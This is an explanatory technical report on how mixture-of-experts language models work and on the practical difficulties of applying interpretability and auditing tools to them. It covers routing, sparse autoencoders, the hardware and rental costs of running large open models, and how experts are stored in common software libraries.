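# Interpreting and Auditing Mixture-of-Experts Language Models

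## How mixture-of-experts models work and what interpretability tools do

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network that uses only a small part of its parameters to process each token (a word or fragment of a word). Like most large language models, it is a transformer, a stack of layers that takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. In a dense model, the feed-forward block is a single network, and every token passes through all of it. An MoE model replaces this network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

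"Expert" is an unfortunate name. It suggests one network for chemistry and another for French, but the word means no more than a trainable sub-network, as *Mixture of Experts (MoEs) in Transformers* (2026) warns. (Hugging Face, the company behind the widely used transformers software library, published that post.)

Interpretability research tries to explain what a model does from the numbers inside it. Auditors use its methods to look for behaviour that a model's answers alone might not reveal. Researchers developed most of these methods on dense models, and some depend on properties that MoE models lack. Following a single token through one layer helps show which ones.

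### One token through one layer

The example here is gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 24 layers, and each MoE block contains 32 experts, four of which process each token. Between blocks, the model represents each token as a vector of 2,880 numbers, called the residual stream. Each block reads from this vector and adds its output to it.

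When the token reaches the MoE block, the model first rescales its vector to a standard size. The router then multiplies the vector by a matrix and gets 32 scores, one per expert. It keeps the four highest and drops the other 28. A softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights adding up to one, converts the four surviving scores into weights. If those scores were 2, 1, 1 and 0, to take an invented case, the weights would be about 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. Each of the four experts processes the same vector, and the block adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights:

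y = Σ g_i(x) · E_i(x), summed over the experts i in the top k

Here x is the token's vector, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, g_i(x) is that expert's weight, and k is the number of experts per token. The block adds y to the residual stream, which feeds the next layer. Each layer has its own router and its own 32 experts, so experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated. A token's routing trace is the record of its 96 expert choices (four in each of 24 layers) and their weights. Dense models have no counterpart to this trace.

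An expert has the same internal build as the feed-forward block of a dense model. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) writes the usual form as

E(x) = W_down (W_up x ⊙ Act(W_gate x))

Two matrices, W_up and W_gate, each map the vector to a list of intermediate numbers. The expert passes one list through a non-linear function, Act, multiplies the two lists entry by entry (the ⊙ sign), and maps the result back to the original width. Each position in the intermediate lists is a neuron. An MoE layer therefore has the same kind of neurons as a standard MLP layer, but they are grouped into experts, and the neurons in each expert switch on and off together.

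The MoE blocks of gpt-oss-20b hold 19.12 billion of its 20.91 billion parameters. Each token uses an eighth of the experts, or about 2.39 billion parameters. Adding 0.64 billion for attention and 0.58 billion for the matrix that turns the final vector into a prediction gives 3.61 billion active parameters, the figure OpenAI publishes. Speed depends mainly on the number of active parameters. The Hugging Face post estimates that an Apple M3 Ultra computer, which can read about 800 gigabytes from memory per second, should produce about 111 tokens a second if it has to read only the active parameters for each token. The measured speed was about 115.

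The router is tiny. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) reports that in DeepSeek-V3, a much larger Chinese model, each router has 1.8 million parameters, while the experts it selects from have 11.3 billion. This helps anyone trying to understand the model, because one small matrix per layer determines which of the layer's billions of expert parameters process a token, and that matrix is easy to extract and study.

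Developers compute the weights in different ways, so a recorded weight of 0.3 does not mean the same thing in every model. Like gpt-oss, Mixtral 8x7B, an early open model from the French company Mistral, applies a softmax to the top scores only (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, *Mixtral of Experts*, 2024). Other routers apply the softmax to all the experts' scores before selecting, so the selected weights add up to less than one unless the model rescales them. DeepSeek-V3 scores each expert independently with a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between zero and one, and then divides each selected score by the total of the selected scores.

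Some models also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router decides. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts both kinds in one equation:

h′ = u + Σ S_j(u) + Σ g_i(u) · R_i(u)

The vector u is the block's input. The S_j are the shared experts, which carry no router weight, and the R_i are the routed experts in the top k. Shared experts are meant to hold knowledge that all tokens need, such as basic grammar, so that the routed experts do not each have to learn a copy of it. How much this helps is unclear. The Qwen team at Alibaba dropped shared experts from its Qwen3 models, and *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that designs with many small experts do not need them. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a smaller model on the Qwen3 pattern, reports that adding a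 shared expert slowed inference and brought no measurable gain in quality. In models that do have a shared expert, a routing trace omits that expert's contribution to the layer's output.

### Load balancing

A router tends to send most tokens to a few experts unless training corrects for this. An expert that happens to do slightly better early in training receives more tokens and improves further, while the others get almost nothing to learn from. Engineers call the result routing collapse. It wastes most of the model's parameters and also hardware, because large models keep their experts on different GPUs and the whole layer has to wait for the busiest one.

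The older remedy is to add an auxiliary loss to the prediction error that training minimises. This penalty grows when the experts with the highest scores also handle the most tokens, and too strong a penalty makes the model worse at its task. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on giving each expert a bias, a number that the model adds to the expert's score when it picks the top eight of 256 but leaves out when it computes the weights. After every training step, the training program lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underloaded ones by a small fixed amount (0.001 for most of the run).

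Both methods affect the data used to interpret the model. With a selection bias, ranking experts by their raw scores does not reliably identify which ones ran; one also needs the biases. More generally, if all experts in a model are about equally busy, this is because its developers trained it that way, so it is little evidence of how the model divides its work.

The scope of the balancing also matters. An auxiliary loss can require even use of experts within each text or only across a large batch of mixed texts. Balancing across a batch allows an expert to be used heavily for program code and not at all for fiction, as long as use is even on average. The DeepSeek team compared the two on a 1-billion-parameter model. Validation loss, a measure of prediction error, was 2.258 with balancing per text and slightly lower, at 2.253, with either balancing per batch or the bias method. The team also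 compared two 16-billion-parameter models, one trained with the auxiliary loss and one with the bias method, and found that expert use differed more between subject areas in the model trained with the bias method. Two models with the same architecture can therefore have quite different routing statistics because of how they were trained.

Developers do not always base such choices on model quality. The Mellum2 developers found that the bias method matched or slightly improved the use of experts in short runs. They kept the auxiliary loss because the major open-source inference frameworks already supported the Qwen3 layout, which uses an auxiliary loss.

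### From eight experts to hundreds

The table gives the main figures for seven open-weight models. Parameter counts come from the developers' documents, including the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) and the model card for *Kimi K3*, a July 2026 model from the same team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The figures for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick come instead from a Qwen Team comparison that lists parameter counts but not expert counts.

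| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Routed experts per MoE layer | Routed experts per token | Share of routed experts used | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 47B | 13B | 8 | 2 | 25% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671B | 37B | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 402B | 17B | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) | 235B | 22B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 0 |
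| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1,000B | 32B | 384 | 8 | 2.1% | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 116.8B | 5.1B | 128 | 4 | 3.1% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2,800B | 104B | 896 | 16 | 1.8% | 2 |

Despite its name, Mixtral 8x7B has fewer than 56 billion parameters, because each layer has eight feed-forward blocks but only one attention block. Some MoE models also have dense layers, including the first three of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers and one of Kimi K3's 93.

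Between the first row and the last, the number of experts in a layer has grown more than a hundredfold, and the share of them that each token uses has fallen from a quarter to less than a fiftieth. The rise in sparsity looks less regular when measured by parameters. Kimi K2 uses 3.2% of its parameters on each token, while Kimi K3 uses 3.7% because it sends tokens through more and larger components. Kimi K3 also has more than three times as many active parameters as Kimi K2, so a model with sparse routing can still be large even when only active parameters are counted.

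Expert counts have grown partly because developers split experts into smaller ones. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024) introduced the pattern that many later models follow. In its two-billion-parameter version, a layer has one shared expert and 63 routed experts, each a quarter of the size of a standard feed-forward block. Each token uses the shared expert and seven routed ones. The layer therefore has the same number of stored and active expert parameters as a layer with 16 full-size experts, two of which are active. But there are only 120 ways to choose two experts from 16, and about 553 million ways to choose seven from 63, so the model can use a more specific set of parameters for each token. This makes interpretation harder, because each expert is a smaller and less self-contained unit, and no one can go through the combinations one by one.

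Kimi K3 goes further by giving its routed experts a compressed version of the token's vector. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model faster, reports that the layers reduce the vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 for these experts, while the router and the shared experts use the full vector. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) explains that narrower experts need less memory, computation and data transfer, so developers can use more of them. Because the routed experts no longer work in the coordinates of the residual stream, a researcher who has found a meaningful direction there has to convert it to the compressed coordinates before looking for it inside an expert.

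Developers accept these complications because adding experts increases a model's total parameters, which lets it store more. If the number of experts used per token stays fixed, the computation per token stays about the same. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) describes the extra computation as negligible but says the added experts require more memory. Before building Kimi K2, the Kimi team tested the benefit by varying the total number of experts while keeping eight active experts and one shared expert. It found that sparser models performed better, a result Guo (2025) reprints from the team's report. However, *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) argues that MoE models overfit more than dense ones when training repeats the same text.

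According to the Hugging Face post, gpt-oss-20b has the quality of a 21-billion-parameter model at the speed of a 3.6-billion one. The Qwen team's evidence supports a weaker claim about how much the mostly idle parameters contribute. The team reports that its MoE base models perform about as well as its dense ones trained on the same data, with a fifth of the active parameters. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has roughly 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, that ratio implies performance equal to a dense model with about 15 billion, far more than its active count but only half its total. This is still a very good deal for a developer whose main expense is computation, and it explains the rapid adoption of MoE models better than the stronger claim does.

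That adoption is clear among open models. The Hugging Face post, from February 2026, lists Qwen 3.5, MiniMax M2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 as major MoE releases of the preceding weeks, and says adoption began to accelerate with the success of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. The design has also spread beyond the best-known laboratories. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion total and 33 billion active parameters, built as part of a national programme.

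There is less evidence about closed models. The same Hugging Face post states as fact that closed laboratories use MoE designs, but the closed product it names is ChatGPT, for which it reports only a long-standing rumour. OpenAI has confirmed that its gpt-oss models use the design, which shows that the company can build MoE models but does not establish whether ChatGPT uses one. The evidence is stronger for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, citing Microsoft's own 2026 publication, lists it among the frontier models that use the compressed kind of MoE layer found in Kimi K3.

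### The tools

Interpretability methods start from activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text, unlike its parameters, which stay fixed. To read or change activations, a researcher attaches a hook, a piece of code that runs whenever a chosen part of the model runs. Activation capture means saving activations for later study, using hooks or some equivalent. Saving one residual-stream vector per layer in gpt-oss-20b takes 69,120 numbers per token, or about 138 gigabytes for a million tokens at two bytes per number. The routing trace for the same text is a few hundred times smaller.

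A probe is a simple classifier trained on captured activations to detect a concept, such as whether a statement is false. The most common kind takes the dot product of the activation vector and a learned vector, adds a constant, and converts the result to a probability. A working probe shows that the information is present at that point in the model, but not that the model uses it.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the unembedding matrix, which the model normally uses only after the final layer. The result is the next-token prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. Repeating this at each layer in order shows how the prediction develops.

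Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. This makes them harder to interpret than monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This works as long as few concepts are active at once, but it means that no coordinate corresponds to just one concept.

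Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to undo superposition. An SAE is a separate network that a researcher trains on captured activations. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)  and  x̂ ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training favors a close match between x̂ and x, with few non-zero entries in f. Each entry of f corresponds to one direction in the activation space, called a feature, and people can often name a feature by reading the texts on which it is active. Because x̂ never matches x exactly, f leaves out some of what the model computes.

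In steering, a researcher adds a vector to the model's activations as it runs and observes how the output changes. The vector might be the direction of an SAE feature or the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts. If adding a supposed "refusal" direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, that is better evidence for the label than a correlation would be.

A white-box audit uses such methods to check whether a model has hidden or unwanted behaviour. The auditor can examine the model's internals as well as its answers. In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only the answers and can miss behaviour that appears only under conditions nobody thought to test.

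Several of these tools work on the residual stream, which MoE and dense models both have. A probe or a logit lens can be applied there without accounting for experts. Experts make it harder to identify which component produced what the probe found, or to understand the effect of an intervention.

### Three assumptions that stop holding

In a dense model, every neuron has a value for every token, even if that value is zero, so a researcher can average a neuron's values over a million tokens or rank texts by them. A neuron inside an expert has no value when the router sends the token to other experts. With evenly balanced routing, that happens on seven of every eight tokens in gpt-oss-20b and on 55 of every 56 in Kimi K3. Filling the gaps with zeros hides whether the neuron's value was zero or its expert did not run. Researchers also have less data on each neuron, since an average routed expert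 in Kimi K3 processes fewer than 18,000 of every million tokens.

Routing also complicates interventions. Adding a steering vector to the residual stream changes the input to later routers, and because each router selects a fixed number of experts, a slight change in scores can swap one expert for another. Part of the intervention's effect may then come from running different parameters, and researchers can't tell how much unless they record the routing.

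Tools for dense models also rely on each component being a separate module, a named object in the program that a hook can attach to. MoE weight files often list experts separately, as DeepSeek-V3's do for the matrices of all 256 routed experts in a layer. But fast software packs these matrices into a single block of memory and applies them in one operation, so the running program may have no separate object for each expert.

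The remaining assumption is that the model fits on one GPU or a few. Some MoE models do. OpenAI stores the expert weights of gpt-oss-120b at 4.25 bits per parameter, so the whole model fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. At the usual 16 bits, DeepSeek-V3's weights alone take up about 1,250 gigabytes, more than fifteen such GPUs can hold. Engineers commonly place different experts of such large models on different GPUs. If eight GPUs split Kimi K3's routed experts evenly, each holds 112 of the 896 in a layer, and a hook on one GPU can access the internals of only those 112.

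## Choosing an open-weight model and finding hardware to run it

The open MoE models that most need auditing are the largest, and few research groups can run them. How much a team loses by studying a smaller model depends on its question. To study how experts come to specialize during training, a team needs checkpoints from different stages of training, so a small model with these checkpoints is more useful than a large one without them. But a team checking a particular deployed model for hidden behavior has to study that model.

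### The candidates

OLMoE-1B-7B, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, is the most open of the models in common use. It has about seven billion parameters and uses about one billion of them on each token. The institute published the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use, and also released the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. A researcher who suspects that one expert handles patent language can check how much patent text was in the training data, and use the checkpoints to find when the router began sending such text to that expert. None of the other models discussed here allows either check. But OLMoE is weak by current standards, and probably too weak to show much of the behaviour that worries auditors.

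gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B are far more capable, and either fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Both carry the Apache 2.0 licence. Qwen also released the base model, meaning the model before its developers trained it to follow instructions, while OpenAI released only the finished reasoning model. That gap matters in an audit. If gpt-oss-20b behaves oddly, nobody outside OpenAI can compare it with its base model to see whether the later training caused the problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B also routes more like the largest models do, with eight of 128 experts per token against four of 32.

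Mixtral 8x7B is now mainly useful for comparison. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) includes it as the least sparse MoE model among its twelve models. Its weights take up about 94 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it needs more hardware than Qwen3-30B-A3B. Researchers can also learn less from it about current designs.

The group of open-weight models near the frontier changes every few months. DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and Llama 4 (April 2025) were in it when they were released, but newer open models have overtaken both. NVIDIA's online catalogue, *Models*, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, meaning roughly three trillion parameters, and Mistral Large 4 as having one trillion parameters, with 52 billion active. DeepSeek-V3 is still useful to study because its weights, its base model and a detailed technical report are all public, and because DeepSeek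 built its reasoning model R1 on it.

| Model | Base model released | Training data released | Closest dense relative | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | yes | yes | OLMo-7B | Apache 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | no | no | none | Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | yes | no | dense Qwen3 models | Apache 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | yes | no | Mistral 7B | Apache 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | yes | no | none of similar date | DeepSeek's own; MIT for the March 2025 update |
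| Llama 4 Maverick | yes | no | none of the same generation | Llama 4 Community License |
| GLM-4.5 | yes | no | none of the same generation | MIT |
| Kimi K2 | yes | no | none | modified MIT |

The licences rarely stop academic work, but Meta's terms for Llama 4 are an exception. They withhold the rights to its multimodal models, which include both released Llama 4 models, from individuals who live in the European Union and companies with their main place of business there. The MIT licence that covers GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 has no such condition. Moonshot's change to the MIT terms affects only very large commercial users, who have to display the name Kimi K2 in their products. A model's licence can also change between versions, as DeepSeek-V3's did, so a team should read the terms attached to the exact files it downloads.

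It is harder to find a dense twin, meaning a dense model that the same developer trained on the same data, so that the two differ only in architecture. Without one, a researcher who finds something unusual in an MoE model cannot easily tell whether the experts cause it. Herbst and colleagues instead paired MoE and dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, from the same family where they could. They also compared OLMoE with the dense OLMo-7B, which has about the same total number of parameters and seven times as many active ones. This comparison controls for total size, but the Allen Institute trained the two models on different mixtures of text and for different lengths of time, so a difference between them could come from the training rather than the architecture. The Qwen3 base models make a cleaner comparison because the Qwen team trained dense and MoE versions on the same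 data, though no dense model can match Qwen3-30B-A3B in both total and active parameters.

### SAEs and lenses that already exist

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for every layer of a model takes a lot of compute, so a small team may choose a model that already has them. Neuronpedia, a public website where people can browse SAE features and the texts that activate them, listed 40 models in October 2026. Only two, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are MoE models.

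The gpt-oss-20b SAEs are the easiest to start with. Andy Arditi, an interpretability researcher, trained them, and Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss BatchTopK SAEs* (2025) lets visitors browse and search their features online. Each SAE decomposes the residual stream vector into about 131,000 features, roughly 45 times the vector's width. The set includes one for layer 11, near the middle of the model's 24 layers.

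*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team, provides SAEs for seven Qwen models, two of which are MoE models (Qwen3-30B-A3B and the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B). For both MoE models, the team trained SAEs on the base model's residual stream at every layer, 48 in the first and 40 in the second. Each layer has two SAEs, one with about 32,000 features, of which 50 are active on any token, and one with about 128,000 features, of which 100 are active.

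Neuronpedia doesn't offer the MoE SAEs for browsing, and its model list includes neither of the two MoE models. The site's *Qwen Scope* displays features for a dense two-billion-parameter model but doesn't let users test them on new text. A team that wants the MoE SAEs has to download them, run the model itself and work out what the features mean. Qwen distributes the SAE files under its own licence, separate from the Apache licence on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

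A 128,000-feature SAE for a vector of 2,048 numbers has two matrices with about 268 million entries each. The full set for the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B has nearly 26 billion parameters, almost as many as the model itself, and takes up about 52 gigabytes at 16 bits. Someone with a single GPU will have to load a few layers at a time or use the narrower version, which is a quarter of the size.

The Qwen team trained its SAEs on base models, so anyone who uses them on a chat version has to check first that the SAEs still reconstruct its activations well. Like Arditi's, they also read the residual stream, so they cannot be used to trace a feature to an expert.

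The best-known resource for a very large MoE model comes from Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. Its *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced two SAEs for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which together cover at most two of the model's 61 layers. Goodfire trained one on a general reasoning dataset, which it also released, and the other on OpenR1-Math, a collection of mathematical problems. Because most independent researchers could not run R1, Goodfire also published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly.

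With these databases, a researcher with a laptop can read what a feature responds to and propose a name for it. Testing the name on new text, or checking whether the feature affects the model's answers, still requires running R1. Running the model can also reveal things that a list of example texts cannot. Goodfire's researchers found that steering R1 from the first token of its reasoning had no useful effect, and that steering worked only after R1 had produced its usual opening, in which it restates what the user has asked.

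Another family of tools requires much smaller downloads. The Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, uses a matrix for each layer that estimates how a small change in that layer's residual stream would change the residual stream near the end of the model. Multiplying an activation by this matrix before applying the unembedding matrix gives a list of words that the model is inclined to produce later. Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 models and supports the gpt-oss family, but the largest model it covers is a dense 70-billion-parameter Llama. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection on Hugging Face, adds lenses for three larger or newer MoE models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, each fitted on only 25 texts. In a model with hundreds of experts per layer, some experts may receive very few tokens from 25 texts, so a team should refit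 a lens on more text before relying on it.

### What a large model costs to run

The cost of running a mixture-of-experts model depends mostly on its total and active parameter counts. A GPU server has to store all the parameters, because any token may need any expert, but it uses only the active ones to compute each token.

The memory needed to store a model's weights is the total number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. DeepSeek released most of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters in an 8-bit format, so the weights take up about 671 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, long the standard for research, has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, which is too little to hold them. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1,342 gigabytes (1,250 in the binary units used earlier). The model also needs memory for the text it is processing and for any activations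 the researcher wants to keep.

The usual estimate of computation is two operations per active parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. With 37 billion active parameters, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token. Meta's largest dense model, Llama 3.1 405B, needs 810 billion, almost eleven times as many, and its 16-bit weights take up 810 gigabytes. Both operation counts leave out the part of attention that grows with text length.

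Renting is the obvious way to get this much memory, but it has become more expensive. According to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*, the cloud company Nebius raised its prices on 1 October 2026 to $4.50 an hour for an NVIDIA H100, $5.40 for an H200 and $9.50 for a B300. These GPUs have 80, 141 and 288 gigabytes of memory, respectively. The table shows what it would cost at those prices to rent machines that could hold various models.

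| Model and format | Weights | Example machine | Memory | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, as released | 14 GB | 1 H100 | 80 GB | $4.50 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 16-bit | 61 GB | 1 H100 | 80 GB | $4.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 671 GB | 8 H200s | 1,128 GB | $43.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense), 16-bit | 810 GB | 8 H200s | 1,128 GB | $43.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16-bit | 1,342 GB | 8 B300s | 2,304 GB | $76.00 |
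| Kimi K3, 4-bit | 1,400 GB | 8 B300s | 2,304 GB | $76.00 |

Once the model is in memory, processing text with it is cheap. An H200 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the software achieves 30% of that, which is optimistic for research code, eight H200s process about 32,000 tokens of input per second with DeepSeek-V3. A million tokens then take about 31 seconds and cost 37 cents. On the same machine, Llama 3.1 405B would take nearly six minutes and cost about $4.10. Loading DeepSeek-V3 from a disk that supplies two gigabytes per second also takes nearly six minutes, and costs more than ten times as much as processing the million tokens. A team that keeps the machine for a 40-hour week pays $1,728, regardless of how many tokens it processes.

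This arithmetic assumes long texts or large batches, and a lot of interpretability work uses neither. If each token in a single 64-token prompt chose its eight of 256 experts independently and evenly, the prompt would use 1 − (1 − 8/256)^64, or about 87%, of the experts in each layer. Each of those experts would handle only about two tokens. At 8 bits, the GPUs would have to read roughly 585 gigabytes from memory, against 405 for the dense Llama model in the same format. Neighbouring tokens often share experts, which lowers the DeepSeek-V3 figure somewhat. For so short a prompt, reading memory takes longer than the calculations do, so DeepSeek-V3 could be the slower of the two. Researchers can avoid this by processing many prompts together.

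Training needs even more memory. The standard method of updating all of a model's weights takes around 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser state. For DeepSeek-V3 that is almost 11 terabytes, more than 75 H200s can hold. An auditor who wants a test case, such as a copy of the model with a known hidden behaviour, will normally train a small set of added parameters instead and leave the original weights unchanged.

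Rental prices vary a lot by seller and type of contract. Akash Network, which runs a marketplace for computing power, put the median H200 price at $4.47 an hour in August 2026, almost exactly what Nebius charged before its increase. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* also lists H200s from $0.79 an hour, but the company can take the machine back at short notice and the price can change every 15 minutes. This arrangement suits a capture job that saves its progress, although the model has to be loaded again after every interruption. Long contracts are cheaper per hour, but few academic projects need eight GPUs every hour for a year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

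A budget written a year ago is probably too small. In October 2026, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published data showing large increases in GPU rental prices since January. Accounts of the data differ on the amounts. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news report, gives 143% and 54%. In both accounts, the price of the H200 rose much more than that of the H100, which hurts people who study large MoE models because they rent the H200 for its memory.

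### Ways round the entry price

The simplest way to reduce the hardware a model needs is quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. At 4 bits, DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 336 gigabytes and fit on three H200s, which together cost $16.20 an hour. A team should first check which format the developer released. The gpt-oss models come already quantised, and NVIDIA lists 8-bit weights as the native format of GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with 320 billion total and 18 billion active parameters. Running such a model in its released format does not alter it. Quantising the weights after release produces a slightly different model, which may also route tokens differently, so a team studying that version has to check that its findings hold for the original.

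CPU offloading keeps most of the weights in a server's main memory, which is much cheaper than GPU memory, and copies them to the GPU as needed. The usual connection between the two carries about 60 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek-V3 in 8-bit form uses 37 gigabytes of weights for each token it generates, so copying them takes about 0.6 seconds per token, or ten minutes for a 1,000-token answer. A dense model with 405 billion parameters would take almost two hours, so the MoE design helps, but ten minutes per answer is still too slow for most steering experiments.

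Offloading suits activation capture better. To process a large batch of text, the program can copy each layer to the GPU once, run every token through it and move on to the next layer. Copying all 671 gigabytes takes about 11 seconds, however many tokens are in the batch. With 100,000 tokens, the calculations on one H100 take around 25 seconds at the 30% efficiency assumed above, so copying increases the total time by less than half. At that rate, one GPU could capture activations for a million tokens in about six minutes. The difficulty is finding a machine with enough main memory. Nebius provides 200 gigabytes with each H100, which is far too little for a one-GPU job on this model.

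Researchers in the United States may not need to rent hardware. DeltaAI, a publicly funded computer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, has nodes with four 96-gigabyte H100s. Each GPU comes with another 120 gigabytes of main memory, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network*. A node's GPUs hold 384 gigabytes in total, too little for DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits, but GPU and main memory together come to 864 gigabytes, so one node could run the model by offloading part of it to main memory. Two national programmes allocate time on DeltaAI to researchers across the country.

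The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets many researchers share one running copy of a model. Northeastern University developed NDIF with NCSA, and it is free to use. Researchers use NNsight, a Python library, to describe what to read or change inside the model. NDIF runs the experiment on a model it has already loaded and sends back the results. Some experiments take a fraction of a second of computing time, as NDIF's *The Fabric* explains, so loading a separate copy for each user would be wasteful. Sharing suits MoE models well because they need a lot of memory to hold their weights but little computation per token for their size. The service loads the weights once, and each user adds only the computation for their own experiments.

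It is less clear how many MoE models NDIF offers. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists gpt-oss-20b among the models available in April 2026 and says users can have others loaded on demand, including checkpoints. NDIF's *Get Started* mentions "DeepSeek-R1 models", which could mean the 671-billion-parameter MoE model or the much smaller dense models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. An unofficial copy of NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* from June 2026 lists the full DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B as "warm" and two smaller Llama models as "hot", on hardware that includes a single machine with eight H200s. That machine has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough for R1 at 8 bits or the 405B Llama model at 16 bits, but not both. "Warm" therefore probably means NDIF loads the model when someone asks for it, so a user may have to wait. Anyone planning a study around R1 should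 check the service's status page first.

*NDIF*, a summary of the NDIF project's tools, makes a good case for the service. Its survey of 184 recent interpretability studies found a 40% gap between the models researchers commonly analyse and frontier systems on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The free hardware is open only to people with an affiliation or a collaborator in the United States, but anyone can run NNsight on their own GPUs.

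University researchers can lack the hardware to study a model like DeepSeek-V3. Herbst and two colleagues at the University of Hamburg studied whether experts are easier to interpret than dense feed-forward blocks. DeepSeek-V3 was an obvious model to include, but they left it out because they lacked the GPU memory and computing power. They expect their findings to hold for it because its routing is about as sparse as that of models they did test. That is a reasonable guess, and a few hundred dollars of rented GPU time could begin to check it if the team also had the engineering time to get its code running across eight GPUs.

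Groups in this position usually study a smaller model from the same family, but models that share a family name can have different architectures. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for which Neuronpedia hosts SAEs, is a dense Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output, and it has no router or experts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is an MoE model and a smaller member of a current family, but NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* lists the July 2026 version at 304 billion parameters, so even this model needs three H200s at 8 bits. A smaller model can also lack the behaviour an auditor is looking for, since some behaviours have appeared only in very large models. It is safer to develop the method and debug the code on the small model, then rent hardware to run the large one for the few hours that the final measurements take.

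## Getting access to routers and experts in common libraries

Hooks are the part of a team's code most likely to need debugging when the team switches from a dense model to an MoE model. On a dense model, a researcher looks up a layer's feed-forward block by name and attaches a hook to save its inputs and outputs. The same code may run on an MoE model without an error but save something the researcher didn't mean to record.

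### One tensor in place of 256 experts

DeepSeek-V3's weight files store three matrices for each of the 256 routed experts in layer 3, 768 in all. One of expert 7's matrices is named `model.layers.3.mlp.experts.7.gate_proj.weight`. The running model may not have a separate module for expert 7 to attach a hook to, even though the expert's weights are stored under their own names.

*Mixture of Experts (MoEs) in Transformers* explains that Hugging Face's Transformers library merges the experts' separate matrices while it loads the model. In its Mixtral example, a tensor (an array of numbers with several dimensions) called gate_up_proj holds W_gate and W_up for all eight experts. Its first dimension is the expert number. Another tensor, down_proj, holds the W_down matrices.

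Reading one expert's weights is still easy, because expert 7 is slice 7 of each tensor. But some models store the matrices transposed, with rows and columns swapped. vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once, has to check for this when it loads a Transformers model. Using a matrix the wrong way round usually causes an error because the dimensions don't match. But gpt-oss-20b's parameter counts imply that its W_down matrix is square, 2,880 by 2,880, so the same mistake there gives wrong results without an error.

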